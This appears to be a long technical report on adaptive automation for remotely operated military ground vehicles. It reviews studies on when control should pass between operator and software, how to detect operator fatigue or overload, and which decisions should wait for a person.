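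A low score also does not show that a person would do better. If noise is corrupting the laser data, an operator with a clear camera picture may well drive better than the software, but if the tracks are spinning in mud, handing over control may not help. So a useful trigger has to identify the problem as well as measure its severity. The right signs to monitor differ between vehicles. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) proposes four, including changes in the voltage that the software commands from the motors. A tracked UGV might need track slip and tilt.

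A designer can also show the operator the score and leave the decision to them. In *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023), eight people controlled a simulated robot, with and without a coloured health bar, while comparing pairs of three-dimensional shapes. When the robot was in poor health, they drove it by hand 65 percent of the time with the bar and 45 percent without it. But they finished no sooner with the bar, and their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95 to 90 percent. The two conditions used different arenas, which may explain part of either difference. One participant knew what to do when the bar was green or red but not when it was amber, which suggests that such a display should recommend an action.

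### Giving help when performance falls

The experiment on missed icon movements described earlier prepared for a test of adaptive automation. In the main experiment of *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used those misses to trigger the automation.

Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each carried out 12 simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. Their tasks were the same as in the preparatory experiment. Each mission had 20 possible drone targets and seven UGV stops, and four icons moved in each half.

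The aid was software that identified the drone's targets. In a third of the missions, participants worked without it. In another third, which the paper calls "static automation", the aid came on halfway through regardless of how participants were doing. In the adaptive missions, it came on halfway through only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the first four icon movements. A written and spoken message announced it, and it stayed on until the end of the mission.

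| | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements detected, second half | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Situation questions answered correctly, second half | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The static and adaptive aids were both much better than no aid. The adaptive aid was also significantly better than the static one on icon movements and workload, but not on the situation questions.

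It is hard to see why the adaptive aid gave a 15-point advantage in detecting changes. It came on for every participant under high load, and under low load it stayed off for only three participants in the first round and one in the second. In about 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants therefore got the same aid at the same moment as in the static missions, so better timing can hardly explain the advantage. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task away from a busy operator helps, but weak evidence that it helps more if software measures the operator first.

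The trigger also depended on very few observations. An operator who detects 60 percent of changes in the long run has an 18 percent chance of catching fewer than two out of four and getting help without needing it. One who detects only 40 percent has a 52 percent chance of catching at least two and getting no help. Because the aid never switched off during a mission, the experiment doesn't show how an operator would cope with getting the task back.

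### Robots that switch drivers

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested both raising and lowering a robot's autonomy. Either the operator drove the robot with a joypad, or it drove itself to a point the operator had clicked on a map.

Their software calculated how fast the robot should be approaching its goal if nothing unexpected stood in the way, and subtracted its actual speed. To ignore brief hesitations, it smoothed this shortfall:

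new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average.

If the average rose above 0.07 metres per second, the software switched to the other mode, whoever was driving. If a robot had been moving well and then stopped completely, with a shortfall of 0.1 metres per second, the switch would take 20 readings. The researchers chose the smoothing and the threshold by replaying earlier trials to find the values that best matched when operators had switched. In a small pilot, however, the software switched too often to be practical.

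The version they later tested replaced the sharp threshold with overlapping bands for small, medium and large shortfalls. It switched modes only if the shortfall was large and the robot was not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably getting out of trouble. Each time the software switched modes, it alerted the operator with an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a synthetic voice that named the new mode and a notice on the screen.

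In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, noise in the laser made the software drive worse. In another, participants had to compare drawings of rotated shapes, which distracted them from driving. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through offices at the University of Birmingham, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for casualties, and sketched what they had found on a floor plan. The averages were:

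| | Teleoperation only | Operator switches | Software switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot: time | – | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Simulated robot: workload | – | 44 | 29 | 33 |
| Simulated robot: switches | – | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Real robot: time | 366 s | 328 s | – | 350 s |
| Real robot: workload | 39 | 26 | – | 30 |
| Real robot: switches | – | 9.1 | – | 15.1 |

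Mixed initiative appears to perform better in the simulated experiment, but participants had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. With mixed initiative, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four participants, which is very little intervention to account for a saving of 44 seconds. Participants said they felt able to neglect the robot because the software would step in, which would explain their lower workload but could also lead to complacency.

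The trials with the real robot allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers varied their order. Operators finished faster when they could switch modes themselves than when they could only teleoperate. Completion times with mixed initiative fell in between, with no clear difference from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict over control. Some operators left the expected path to read a hazard sign more closely, or slowed down to squeeze past a box in a doorway. The software detected poor progress and took over. It made an average of 3.4 switches per run, and operators whose runs had more switches took longer, although slow runs would also have caused more switches. A UGV operator who correctly stops to examine a suspected mine would trigger the same response. A button that suspends automatic switching during an inspection would help, as would a period after each manual takeover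 in which the software cannot take control back.

### A rule that does not flicker

As in the failed pilot, a score that hovers around a threshold causes repeated switching if the same threshold governs changes in both directions. Engineers avoid this by using a different threshold for each direction, an arrangement called hysteresis, and by requiring the score to stay past a threshold for some time before the level of autonomy changes.

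Suppose an operator is steering a supply UGV by hand while answering the radio and judging images of possible mines. The score is the percentage of recent calls and images that the operator has dealt with correctly and on time. The rule is:

- If the score stays below 60 percent for 20 seconds, raise autonomy, so that the vehicle steers itself.
- If the score stays above 80 percent for 60 seconds, lower autonomy, so that the operator steers again.

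If the score crosses back over the threshold before the time is up, the count starts again from zero. Here is an invented stretch of a mission, with a single threshold of 70 percent and no delay for comparison:

| Time (seconds) | Score | Single threshold | Gap and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 85% | Operator steers | Operator steers |
| 30–40 | 65% | Vehicle takes over | No change: not below 60% |
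| 40–50 | 75% | Operator takes over | No change |
| 50–65 | 55% | Vehicle takes over | No change: only 15 seconds |
| 65–80 | 72% | Operator takes over | No change: count starts again |
| 80–110 | 50% | Vehicle takes over | Vehicle takes over at 100 |
| 110–140 | 76% | Operator takes over | No change: not above 80% |
| 140–180 | 84% | No change | No change: only 40 seconds |
| 180–190 | 78% | No change | No change: count starts again |
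| 190–260 | 86% | No change | Operator takes over at 250 |

The single threshold produces six changes in 80 seconds, while the rule produces two in four minutes. The rule needs both the gap and the delays to prevent flicker. The gap prevents switching when the score drifts between 60 and 80 percent, however long that lasts, and the delays prevent it when the score briefly leaves that range, as it does at 50 seconds.

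The delay is longer for lowering autonomy because mistakes in that direction usually have worse consequences. An extra minute of automation does little harm if the vehicle is driving well, but an operator who gets the steering back too soon may not be ready for it. Hunt and colleagues found that a task can still feel hard just after a small drop in load, which is another reason to wait.

Even with this rule, the steering could pass back and forth between operator and vehicle up to 45 times an hour, since a full cycle takes at least 20 + 60 = 80 seconds. This could happen if the operator's score is high only because the vehicle is steering. After a minute of good scores, the operator gets the steering back, becomes overloaded again and loses it 20 seconds later. Because the score alone does not show whether the operator has recovered, the software could also check that the cause of the overload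 has passed, for example that radio traffic has died down, or double the 60-second delay after each failed return.

A vehicle at 8 km/h travels 44 metres during the 20-second delay, so the rule is far too slow for a ditch or a mine. The vehicle needs a separate event trigger that stops it at once. The delay also does not protect against chance if the score rests on too few results. If the operator handles only ten calls and images in two minutes, 20 seconds adds one or two results, and a single unlucky miss can hold the score below 60 percent for the whole delay. These thresholds and times are only examples, and a unit would have to set its own from trials with its own operators.

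### Allowing for experience

The same rule may not suit both new and experienced operators. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation on to measure how much more ground the robot covered.

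The 11 novices intervened earlier than the more experienced participants, often as soon as the robot stalled, while the others gave it time to recover. With novices intervening, the robot covered no more ground than it did alone. The 11 intermediate participants and the five experts both improved on the robot's own performance. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

The differences are tentative because the study had only five experts. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Because the simulation stopped at the first intervention, the study cannot show whether novices would have corrected their own mistakes.

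Jiang and colleagues propose that robots estimate an operator's expertise from behaviour and adjust their autonomy to match, but they did not build such a system. Bennie Lewis and colleagues built one in 2013. Their software grouped operators by measures such as how long they took and how often they sent commands, then gave more automation to those who needed it. It did not account for people improving with practice. If a vehicle adjusted its autonomy to expertise, a novice who stepped in too early might see a prompt such as "Vehicle still trying, wait 10 seconds?", while an expert's command would take effect immediately.

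Software can also learn by trial and error when to change the level of autonomy. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), a paper on robots that dismantle car batteries, cites ATA-HRL, a system that learned to reassign tasks and choose autonomy modes for teams of several people and robots. ATA-HRL reportedly outperformed fixed levels of autonomy when mission conditions changed. A learned rule may fit a mission better than hand-picked thresholds, but it will be harder for the operator to predict.

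### Surprise, and confusion over who is driving

Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that people may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do. An operator who looks back at the screen and finds the vehicle steering itself has to work out when and why that changed, which adds work just when the system should be reducing it.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the software should either ask permission to change the level of autonomy or announce the change and go ahead unless the operator objects. They would let it act without permission only for specific safety or tactical responses. Asking permission interrupts the operator, so when the software takes over the steering, it can announce the change, give the reason and proceed. When it returns the steering, it should wait for the operator to accept, because silence may mean that the operator isn't looking.

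Operators also need practice with changes in autonomy. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a two-armed robot, some with help that adapted to their emotional state. On the first task, this group rated its mental workload at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for people who had no help. The paper attributes the difference to the effort of getting used to the robot's interventions. Handling objects differs from driving, but a crew that first encounters automatic switching on a real supply run could face the same extra workload.

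Confusion over who is driving is more dangerous than surprise, because the operator may assume that the software is steering while the software waits for the operator's input. The display should always show, in the same place, whether the operator or the software is driving, based on confirmation from the vehicle. If it only repeats the operator's last request, it will be wrong whenever jamming has blocked the command. A handover could require the operator to press a button and move the steering control, and the vehicle could slow to a stop if the operator does neither.

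Touch cues may help alert operators to a handover. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people watched ground vehicles and drones for hazards, and touch cues improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. The experiment did not include mode changes, so its results are a reason to try a vibrating controller as a handover signal but don't show that one would work.

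The confusion is harder to prevent when a person and software steer at the same time. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on how remotely driven robots judge terrain, warns that a robot may override a reasonable command. An operator who steers left and gets no response may think the link has failed and push harder. A short message such as "Left turn refused: slope too steep" would prevent that, and would let the operator insist on the turn if they can see that the slope is only tall grass.

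### Fading skill and poor self-judgement

An adaptive system that takes over whenever driving gets difficult deprives operators of practice at difficult driving. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list skill loss among the risks of automation, but they do not measure how quickly it happens in UGV operators. The usual remedy is to return the task to the operator from time to time. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session and found that they noticed automation failures better afterwards, though this result concerns attention more than skill. To maintain steering skill, a unit could have operators drive the empty return trip by hand, or practise at the base on the kinds of ground where the software usually takes over.

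A different weakness of adaptable automation is that it relies on operators to know when they need help. In Jiang and colleagues' study, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, although the novices' interventions achieved less. The intermediate group's rating was only 4.2. These figures come from the 19 people who completed the ratings, but they fit the earlier finding that sleep-deprived people hardly notice how much worse they have become.

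How often operators switch modes also depends partly on habit. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, people who switched often when only they could change modes also switched often when the software could do so too (a correlation of 0.85). Switching more often was not associated with better performance. When only the software could switch, it needed about three changes to do what had taken the operators ten.

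Some changes in autonomy can be based on measured results, so that the operator does not have to ask for help. But Chiou and colleagues' software took control from operators who had slowed down for good reason. Before giving the operator or the software the final say, a unit could run the software for a few weeks without letting it act, recording when it would have changed the level and when the operator did. Comparing both records with the places where vehicles got stuck would show whose timing was better on each stretch.

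## Can a system tell that its operator is tired or overloaded?

Software that measures only an operator's performance can't detect tiredness or overload until the operator makes mistakes. Sensors might give an earlier warning, because a person's eyes, heartbeat, brain activity and hand movements can change while their performance is still good. But all of these also change for reasons unrelated to the work.

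### What each signal measures

| Signal | Typical change | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid closure | Eyes stay shut longer with sleepiness | Glare, dry air, looking down at a keyboard |
| Gaze and blinks | Fewer blinks under visual load, more with fatigue | Screen layout, type of task |
| Pupil size | Widens with mental effort | Light in the room or on the screen |
| Heart-rate variability | Usually falls as mental demand rises | Movement, heat, breathing, emotion |
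| EEG | More theta waves over the front of the head as demand on memory rises | Head movement, jaw and face muscles |
| Skin conductance | Rises with arousal | Heat, exertion, fear |
| Speech | Higher pitch under stress, slower and flatter when tired | Background noise, bad news |
| Posture | Slumping and nodding with sleepiness | Seat, body armour, vehicle motion |
| Input behaviour | Slower movements and longer pauses under load | Terrain, link delay, driving style |

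The usual eyelid measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time that the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. Six seconds of closure in a minute gives a score of 10 percent. In the late 1990s, David Dinges and colleagues kept people awake for 42 hours and found that PERCLOS tracked their lapses of attention better than the other measures they tested. But PERCLOS measures sleepiness, so an overloaded operator staring wide-eyed at the screen would score near zero.

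The signals with the closest link to mental effort are hard to record outside a laboratory. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviewed 37 recent sources. The best-supported EEG sign was a rise in theta waves over the front of the head, which averaged 0.68 standard deviations. Pupils widened by a similar amount in difficult educational tasks. Heart measures are easier to record, and 16 of the 25 experiments in the review used them, but they reflect general arousal. The review found no signal that was both specific to mental load and ready for field use.

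A signal may also respond to only one kind of load. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) found that people blinked less during visually demanding tasks, but that blinks did not correlate significantly with reported workload in a communications task. A blink counter could therefore fail to detect that radio communications are overloading a UGV operator.

Monitoring the operator's inputs needs no extra sensor, because the controller already records every movement. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026), people spent a larger share of the time giving the robot no commands in the task they rated most mentally demanding. *Predicting Subjective Usability from Kinematic Data in IMU-Based Robotic Teleoperation* links irregular movements to a worse experience. But a pause does not always mean overload,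 since the operator may have stopped to examine a suspected mine.

### From a heartbeat to a change in automation

Suppose a UGV's software uses heart-rate variability to decide whether to take over the steering. It has to go through several steps:

1. **Find the beats.** A chest sensor samples the heart's voltage hundreds of times a second. The software picks out each beat and discards false or irregular ones.
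2. **Calculate a measure.** Four successive intervals last 800, 830, 790 and 820 milliseconds, so they differ by 30, 40 and 30. A common measure, RMSSD, squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 34 milliseconds. A real calculation would use many more beats.
3. **Compare it with the person's baseline.** If this operator usually scores 45, with a standard deviation of 6, then 34 is unusually low. For someone who usually scores 30, it would be slightly high.
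4. **Estimate the operator's state.** A model combines the result with other signals to give a probability of overload. It learns to do this from earlier recordings, usually labelled with people's own workload ratings.
5. **Decide whether to act.** The probability feeds into a switching rule like the one described earlier, with its gap and delays.

In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025) followed the first four steps with helicopter pilots in a realistic simulator. They subtracted each pilot's average on an easy flight from the body signals. They set each pilot's threshold for high workload at the level that a quarter of the pilot's own ratings on that flight exceeded. Most of their estimates used 50 seconds of data. A supply UGV at 8 km/h would travel 111 metres in that time, before any delay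 in the switching rule.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes research that includes the fifth step, using a running estimate of workload to trigger assistance.

### How much the signals explained for UGV operators

In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews describes a simulation in which about 150 people, with an average age under 20, operated a UGV. For the threat detection task, they looked for dangerous people in the vehicle's video. For the change detection task, which was harder, they watched for changes to icons on a map. They did the tasks separately and together, with events arriving at three rates.

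The researchers recorded heart activity, EEG, eye movements, pupil size, blood flow to the brain, and oxygen levels in the front of the brain. After each of 12 conditions, participants completed the NASA-TLX and a questionnaire on distress, worry and engagement with the task.

These signals don't seem to measure a single thing called workload. Most correlations between different kinds of sensor were close to zero, so people who scored high on one kind were usually no more likely to score high on another. No body signal had a correlation above 0.19 with the NASA-TLX score.

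The signals also reacted to different aspects of the work. Change detection produced stronger theta waves and lower heart-rate variability than threat detection. Doing both tasks at once did not affect either signal, but it shortened how long people's eyes rested on one spot. A system that monitored only the heart would have missed the change from one task to two.

Heart-rate variability, EEG beta waves and the length of eye fixations were the most useful body signals for predicting accuracy in change detection. Each explained about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy, and together they explained about 20 percent. The questionnaires alone explained about 32 percent, and all the measures combined explained 40 percent. In threat detection, EEG alpha activity was the only body signal reliably linked to accuracy, and it explained 3 percent of the variation.

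These percentages describe differences between people, averaged over the whole session. They suggest which operators might struggle, but adaptive automation must detect when a particular operator is struggling. In *Metrics For Individual Differences In Eeg Response To Cognitive Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2017) likewise predicted performance best by combining reported stress, heart-rate variability and eye fixations with EEG measures taken at baseline. A baseline measure might help plan a shift, but it can't detect a change during it.

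### An alarm that adjusts to the operator's brain

Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose using EEG to adjust how many alerts a building-site monitoring system raises. The system would raise more alerts if the operator's brain activity suggested that they were poor at spotting hazards, and fewer for a good observer, who would then have fewer false alarms to check.

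To test whether EEG could support this, Zhou and Liao showed 70 construction workers 120 photographs of building sites, each for up to three seconds. Half the photographs showed hazards. The task was difficult. Average accuracy was between 59 and 66 percent, depending on the type of hazard, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zhou and Liao sorted the workers into high, medium and low performers, then trained a model to identify each worker's group from the first second of EEG after a photograph appeared.

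The model identified the right group 66 to 70 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three groups would be right 33 percent of the time, although always naming the largest group would do better if the groups were unequal in size.

The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on a new person. Zhou and Liao used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, but they don't say whether they kept each worker's recordings in only one of the two sets. If the same workers appeared in both, the model could have succeeded partly by recognising individual workers' brain patterns.

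Zhou and Liao also never ran the adaptive alarm. It would send the most false alarms to the operators it rated as least able to tell them from real ones. Experiments described earlier suggest that those operators might start to ignore it. A UGV that adjusted its mine warnings this way would need a live trial first.

### Controls often reveal more than the body

Roques and colleagues gave their model 76 measures of the pilot's body, the movement of the controls and the state of the helicopter. Given one moment of high workload and one of low, the model ranked them correctly about 84 percent of the time. Data from the controls or the helicopter alone predicted workload better than body signals alone. The study had only nine pilots, and the researchers had to discard data from two of them because of faulty sensors.

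Odoh, Landowska and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, a study of 35 people who moved a ring along a wire using a remote robot arm. Meanwhile, they listened to digits and, in the hardest condition, had to say whether each matched the one three places earlier. The arm moved 15 percent more slowly in the hardest condition than in the easiest. Pulse and skin conductance did not differ reliably with the difficulty of the memory task. Differences in brain oxygen appeared when people did the memory task alone but disappeared when they also controlled the robot.

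The ring touched the wire about as often in every condition, so participants may have slowed down to stay accurate. Software that counted only errors would have missed the extra load. But speed varied a lot between runs. If the speeds followed bell curves, a randomly chosen hard run would be slower than a randomly chosen easy run only about 60 percent of the time. The analysis also treats each person's 12 runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

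Control data are useful for monitoring a teleoperator, who is always steering. They are much less useful in supervised autonomy, where an operator may touch nothing for 20 minutes, whether alert or asleep. Roques and colleagues' model also seemed less accurate during tasks that did not show up in the control and aircraft data.

### What military studies add

Recent military results are mixed. *One size does not fit all* (Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge, 2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, used heart and pupil data to distinguish low from high demand in a simple flight simulator. The model was right 70.5 percent of the time, or 80.4 percent when it predicted participants' own workload ratings. However, there were only three participants, all civilians, and they included members of the research team. The test of demand also left out the middle levels, which are the hardest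 to classify.

*Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* reports a much less encouraging result from fourteen experienced F-16 pilots. The pilots reported increasing mental effort as a simulated mission went on, but EEG, heart rate and skin conductance together explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in their ratings. The researchers attributed this partly to differences between the pilots and to the small differences in difficulty between conditions, both of which would also be problems with a UGV crew.

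All of these experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. Alsanousi and Prabhu found few evaluations in real operations, and *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* reports few if any military examples of models that predict mental performance. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, list continuous assessment from unobtrusive sensors among the US Army's research aims.

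### Overload and underload need opposite responses

Suppose an operator on the supply run has missed three radio calls. If they are overloaded, the vehicle should take over the steering or hold back routine messages. If they have stopped paying attention out of boredom, taking away the steering could make matters worse, and a task, a change of role or a break would help more. An operator who is short of sleep needs to be replaced.

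Distressed and disengaged operators can show the same outward signs. In a one-hour drone simulation that Matthews describes, 101 students handled several tasks at once. Under high load, both the more distressed and the less engaged participants neglected more of the work. The more distressed participants also made more errors, but engagement had no reliable link to accuracy.

Body signals do not always distinguish the two states either. Alsanousi and Prabhu report that brain activation may fall at very high workload, so an overwhelmed operator can look like one who has stopped trying. When Matthews's group overloaded operators in another drone simulation, heart-rate variability rose instead of falling, possibly because the operators were trying to control their emotions.

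A system can often use the mission log to tell whether an operator who misses calls is overloaded. An operator who misses calls while four images are waiting is probably overloaded, while one who misses them after 20 quiet minutes probably is not. Long eyelid closures would point to sleepiness in either case.

### Why half the alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate detector gives many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10 percent of the time, and a detector catches 80 percent of overload and correctly clears 90 percent of normal moments. Out of 1,000 moments:

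| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms (47 percent) are right. If the detector makes one judgement a minute, the operator gets about ten alarms an hour, and more than five of them are false. If overload occurs only 2 percent of the time, 14 percent of alarms are right.

This detector is better than Roques and colleagues' model. If their model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would have to raise false alarms in about 29 percent of normal moments to catch 80 percent of overload. If operators were overloaded 10 percent of the time, only 23 percent of its alarms would be right.

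Waiting for two alarms in a row would help if the errors were independent. The example detector would then catch 64 percent of overload and give false alarms in only 1 percent of normal moments, so 88 percent of its double alarms would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a hot vehicle or a frightening radio message can distort the signals for several minutes.

Using the detector when overload is likely also helps. If operators are overloaded 40 percent of the time when the radio is busy and a vehicle has stopped, and the detector is as accurate as before, 84 percent of its alarms in that situation will be right.

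How accurate an overload alarm needs to be depends on what it triggers. A 47 percent chance that the operator is overloaded is a good enough reason to delay a routine message by 30 seconds, but a poor one to take the controls from someone who is steering around a mine.

### Heat, movement and a new person at the controls

Ukrainian operators who drive from a basement are fairly easy to monitor because they sit in front of a screen, where cameras can take some measurements without touching them. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used a webcam to count operators' blinks and a thermal camera to measure their facial temperature, but measuring skin conductance still required a sensor on the body.

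A crew in a moving armoured vehicle is harder to monitor. Shaking and muscle activity disturb EEG in the same frequency bands used to measure mental workload. A helmet can press on the electrodes or shift them, and night-vision goggles can block an eye camera's view. The headset used in the OFFSET swarm trials left no room for an eye tracker.

For an operator on foot, heart rate mostly shows how hard they are walking. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* describes a chest strap that recorded both heartbeats and movement while military clinicians treated simulated casualties. With both records, software can at least ignore heart data collected during exertion.

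Heat can affect bodily signs of workload even when the operator is sitting still. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) tested people working with a robot under 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light. Bodily signs of workload rose with temperature, while task performance stayed stable. The paper interprets this as hidden workload that performance measures alone would miss. This may be right, but a UGV that relied on these signs could take over the steering because the cabin was hot rather than because the operator was overloaded.

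A model also has to work for people whose data it was not trained on. Vogl and colleagues' models were on average 13 percent more accurate when trained for one person, but each participant provided between 6.8 and 10.8 hours of recordings. At that rate, a unit with 20 operators would need 136 to 216 hours. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, the trials were too short for the robot's assistance to adapt fully to each person. Heart measures also drift with fatigue and time on the job, so a baseline recorded on Monday morning may not suit the same operator on Thursday night.

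### What operators will accept

Recordings that show overload can also show a heart condition, a hangover or a glance at a phone. An operator who expects them to end up in a personnel file has a good reason to loosen the sensor strap or cover the camera. In a 2023 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, truck drivers who had a camera facing them in the cab rated their approval of it at about 2 out of 10 on average.

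Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has given civilian operators some protection by banning systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and it does not apply to purely military systems. Soldiers may also find it hard to refuse an order to wear a sensor.

Another risk is that an enemy could obtain military recordings and learn which crews were exhausted. In 2018 a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases. Wireless sensors also give off radio signals, which is a drawback near the front.

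A unit could reduce these risks by processing the signals on the operator's own equipment, keeping only the estimated state, and deleting it after the shift. It should also decide in advance who may see the results and whether they can be used for discipline. Recording operators without a clear use for the data reduces their privacy without improving safety. Uber, for example, filmed its Tempe operator but rarely reviewed the footage.

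### Simpler ways to check

Duty limits need no sensors. US rules allow most truck drivers up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours off. UGV operators would need much shorter stints at the screen, since people keeping watch can begin to miss things within half an hour. Limits protect everyone equally and raise few privacy concerns, but they require enough staff and don't account for an operator who slept badly before a shift.

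A timed check-in requires the operator to press a button at intervals. If the interval is five minutes, an operator who falls asleep at a random moment goes unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average, during which a vehicle at 8 km/h travels 333 metres. More frequent checks shorten that distance but become a nuisance, and people can learn to press the button without thinking. A simple question about the scene, such as which side of the track the ditch is on, would test awareness as well as wakefulness.

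Check-ins suit quiet stretches, when an operator is more likely to be bored than busy. They are also useful with an imperfect sensor. If an eyelid camera detects signs of sleepiness, the system can present a question before doing anything else, so a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the operator's time. If the sensor readings suggest overload, a question would add to the load, so it is better to hold back messages and see whether performance recovers.

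Task performance is the most direct check, because missed calls and slow answers are what the unit wants to prevent. However, a quiet run may produce no results to measure. It makes sense to start with duty limits and rotation, then use the records that the unit's vehicles and radios already produce. An eyelid camera could also help on night shifts, when sleepiness is more common and more of the camera's alarms are therefore correct. EEG would need far better field results to justify wearing a headset on a supply run.

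## Which decisions should wait for a person, and what should the vehicle do meanwhile?

Even a rested, attentive operator can make only a limited number of decisions in an hour. An operator who has to decide what to do about every ditch has less attention left for mines and weapons. Yevhenii Lesin, deputy commander of Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, told a conference in Lviv that autonomy should save people's time "so that they can make decisions on how to apply the tool", according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026).

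### Sorting the decisions

A decision deserves a person's attention if the vehicle cannot undo it and an error would do great harm. Whether the vehicle can afford to ask also depends on how long the decision can wait. Four decisions that a UGV may face compare as follows:

| Decision | Can the vehicle undo it? | Harm from an error | How long can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a path round a fallen tree | Usually, by reversing | Lost minutes, perhaps a stuck vehicle | Minutes in cover, seconds in the open |
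| Crossing near people | Not after hitting someone | Injury or death | As long as the vehicle can safely stand still |
| Entering a suspected minefield | Rarely, since the way out is dangerous too | Loss of the vehicle and whatever it carries | Usually minutes or hours |
| Firing | No | Death, possibly of civilians or friendly soldiers | Hours in a planned attack, seconds in self-defence |

The vehicle can normally choose its own path. It should stop near people without asking, because stopping is easy to undo and a delay could kill someone. It can then ask before moving off. Decisions about minefields and firing should normally wait for a person.

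An operator can make some of these decisions before departure. Drawing a boundary around a suspected minefield takes a minute at a desk, and the vehicle then doesn't have to request a decision at each dark patch along the edge.

### What an answer is worth

Take a vehicle that would choose wrongly 4 percent of the time, and an operator who would choose wrongly 1 percent of the time. An error costs 100 units and each minute of waiting costs 1. If the vehicle decides alone, errors cost 4 units on average. If it asks, they cost 1 unit, plus 1 for every minute until the answer arrives. Asking therefore pays only if the answer comes within 3 minutes. In general, the longest wait worth accepting is

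(vehicle's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error ÷ cost of a minute's wait.

Those 3 minutes have to cover everything from the request to the answer. In the earlier queueing example with four vehicles, a request waited 1.3 minutes on average and then took 2 minutes to deal with, for a total of 3.3 minutes, which is slightly too long.

The limit on waiting varies widely with the situation. If an error counts as a loss of 1,000, the vehicle can wait half an hour. If the vehicle is standing in view of enemy drones and each minute of waiting counts as a loss of 6, it can wait only 30 seconds. A tired operator who errs 3 percent of the time is worth waiting for only if the answer comes within a minute.

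The formula uses only the ratio between the harm of losing a vehicle and the harm of leaving it in the open for a minute, so it works even though nobody can measure either harm exactly. A commander can set the ratio by deciding how many minutes they would let the vehicle stand where it is to avoid one mistake that would lose it.

An average error rate also doesn't show which decisions are worth asking about. A vehicle might err 1 percent of the time on nine decisions out of ten and 31 percent of the time on the tenth, for an average of 4 percent. Asking about the nine easy decisions is pointless, because the operator does no better than the vehicle. For the hard one, an answer is worth waiting up to 30 minutes for. A vehicle that could recognise the hard decisions would send a tenth as many requests as one that asked about every decision, with no loss of accuracy.

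### Learning where to ask

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe software that learns from its operator's responses where it needs help. A **competence-aware system** chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy for carrying it out:

- **No autonomy:** a person does it by hand.
- **Verified autonomy:** the system asks for approval and does nothing until it gets it.
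- **Supervised autonomy:** the system acts while a person watches and can override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the system acts with nobody involved.

For every situation, the system keeps a list of the autonomy levels it may use and an estimate of how the person would respond at each. It then looks for the plan that it expects to take the least human effort and system time overall. If the operator has approved nearly every request at a certain kind of junction, asking there takes attention and rarely changes the outcome, so the system favors a higher level. But it needs a person's permission before trying a level that is not yet on its list. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with short lists wherever failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility.

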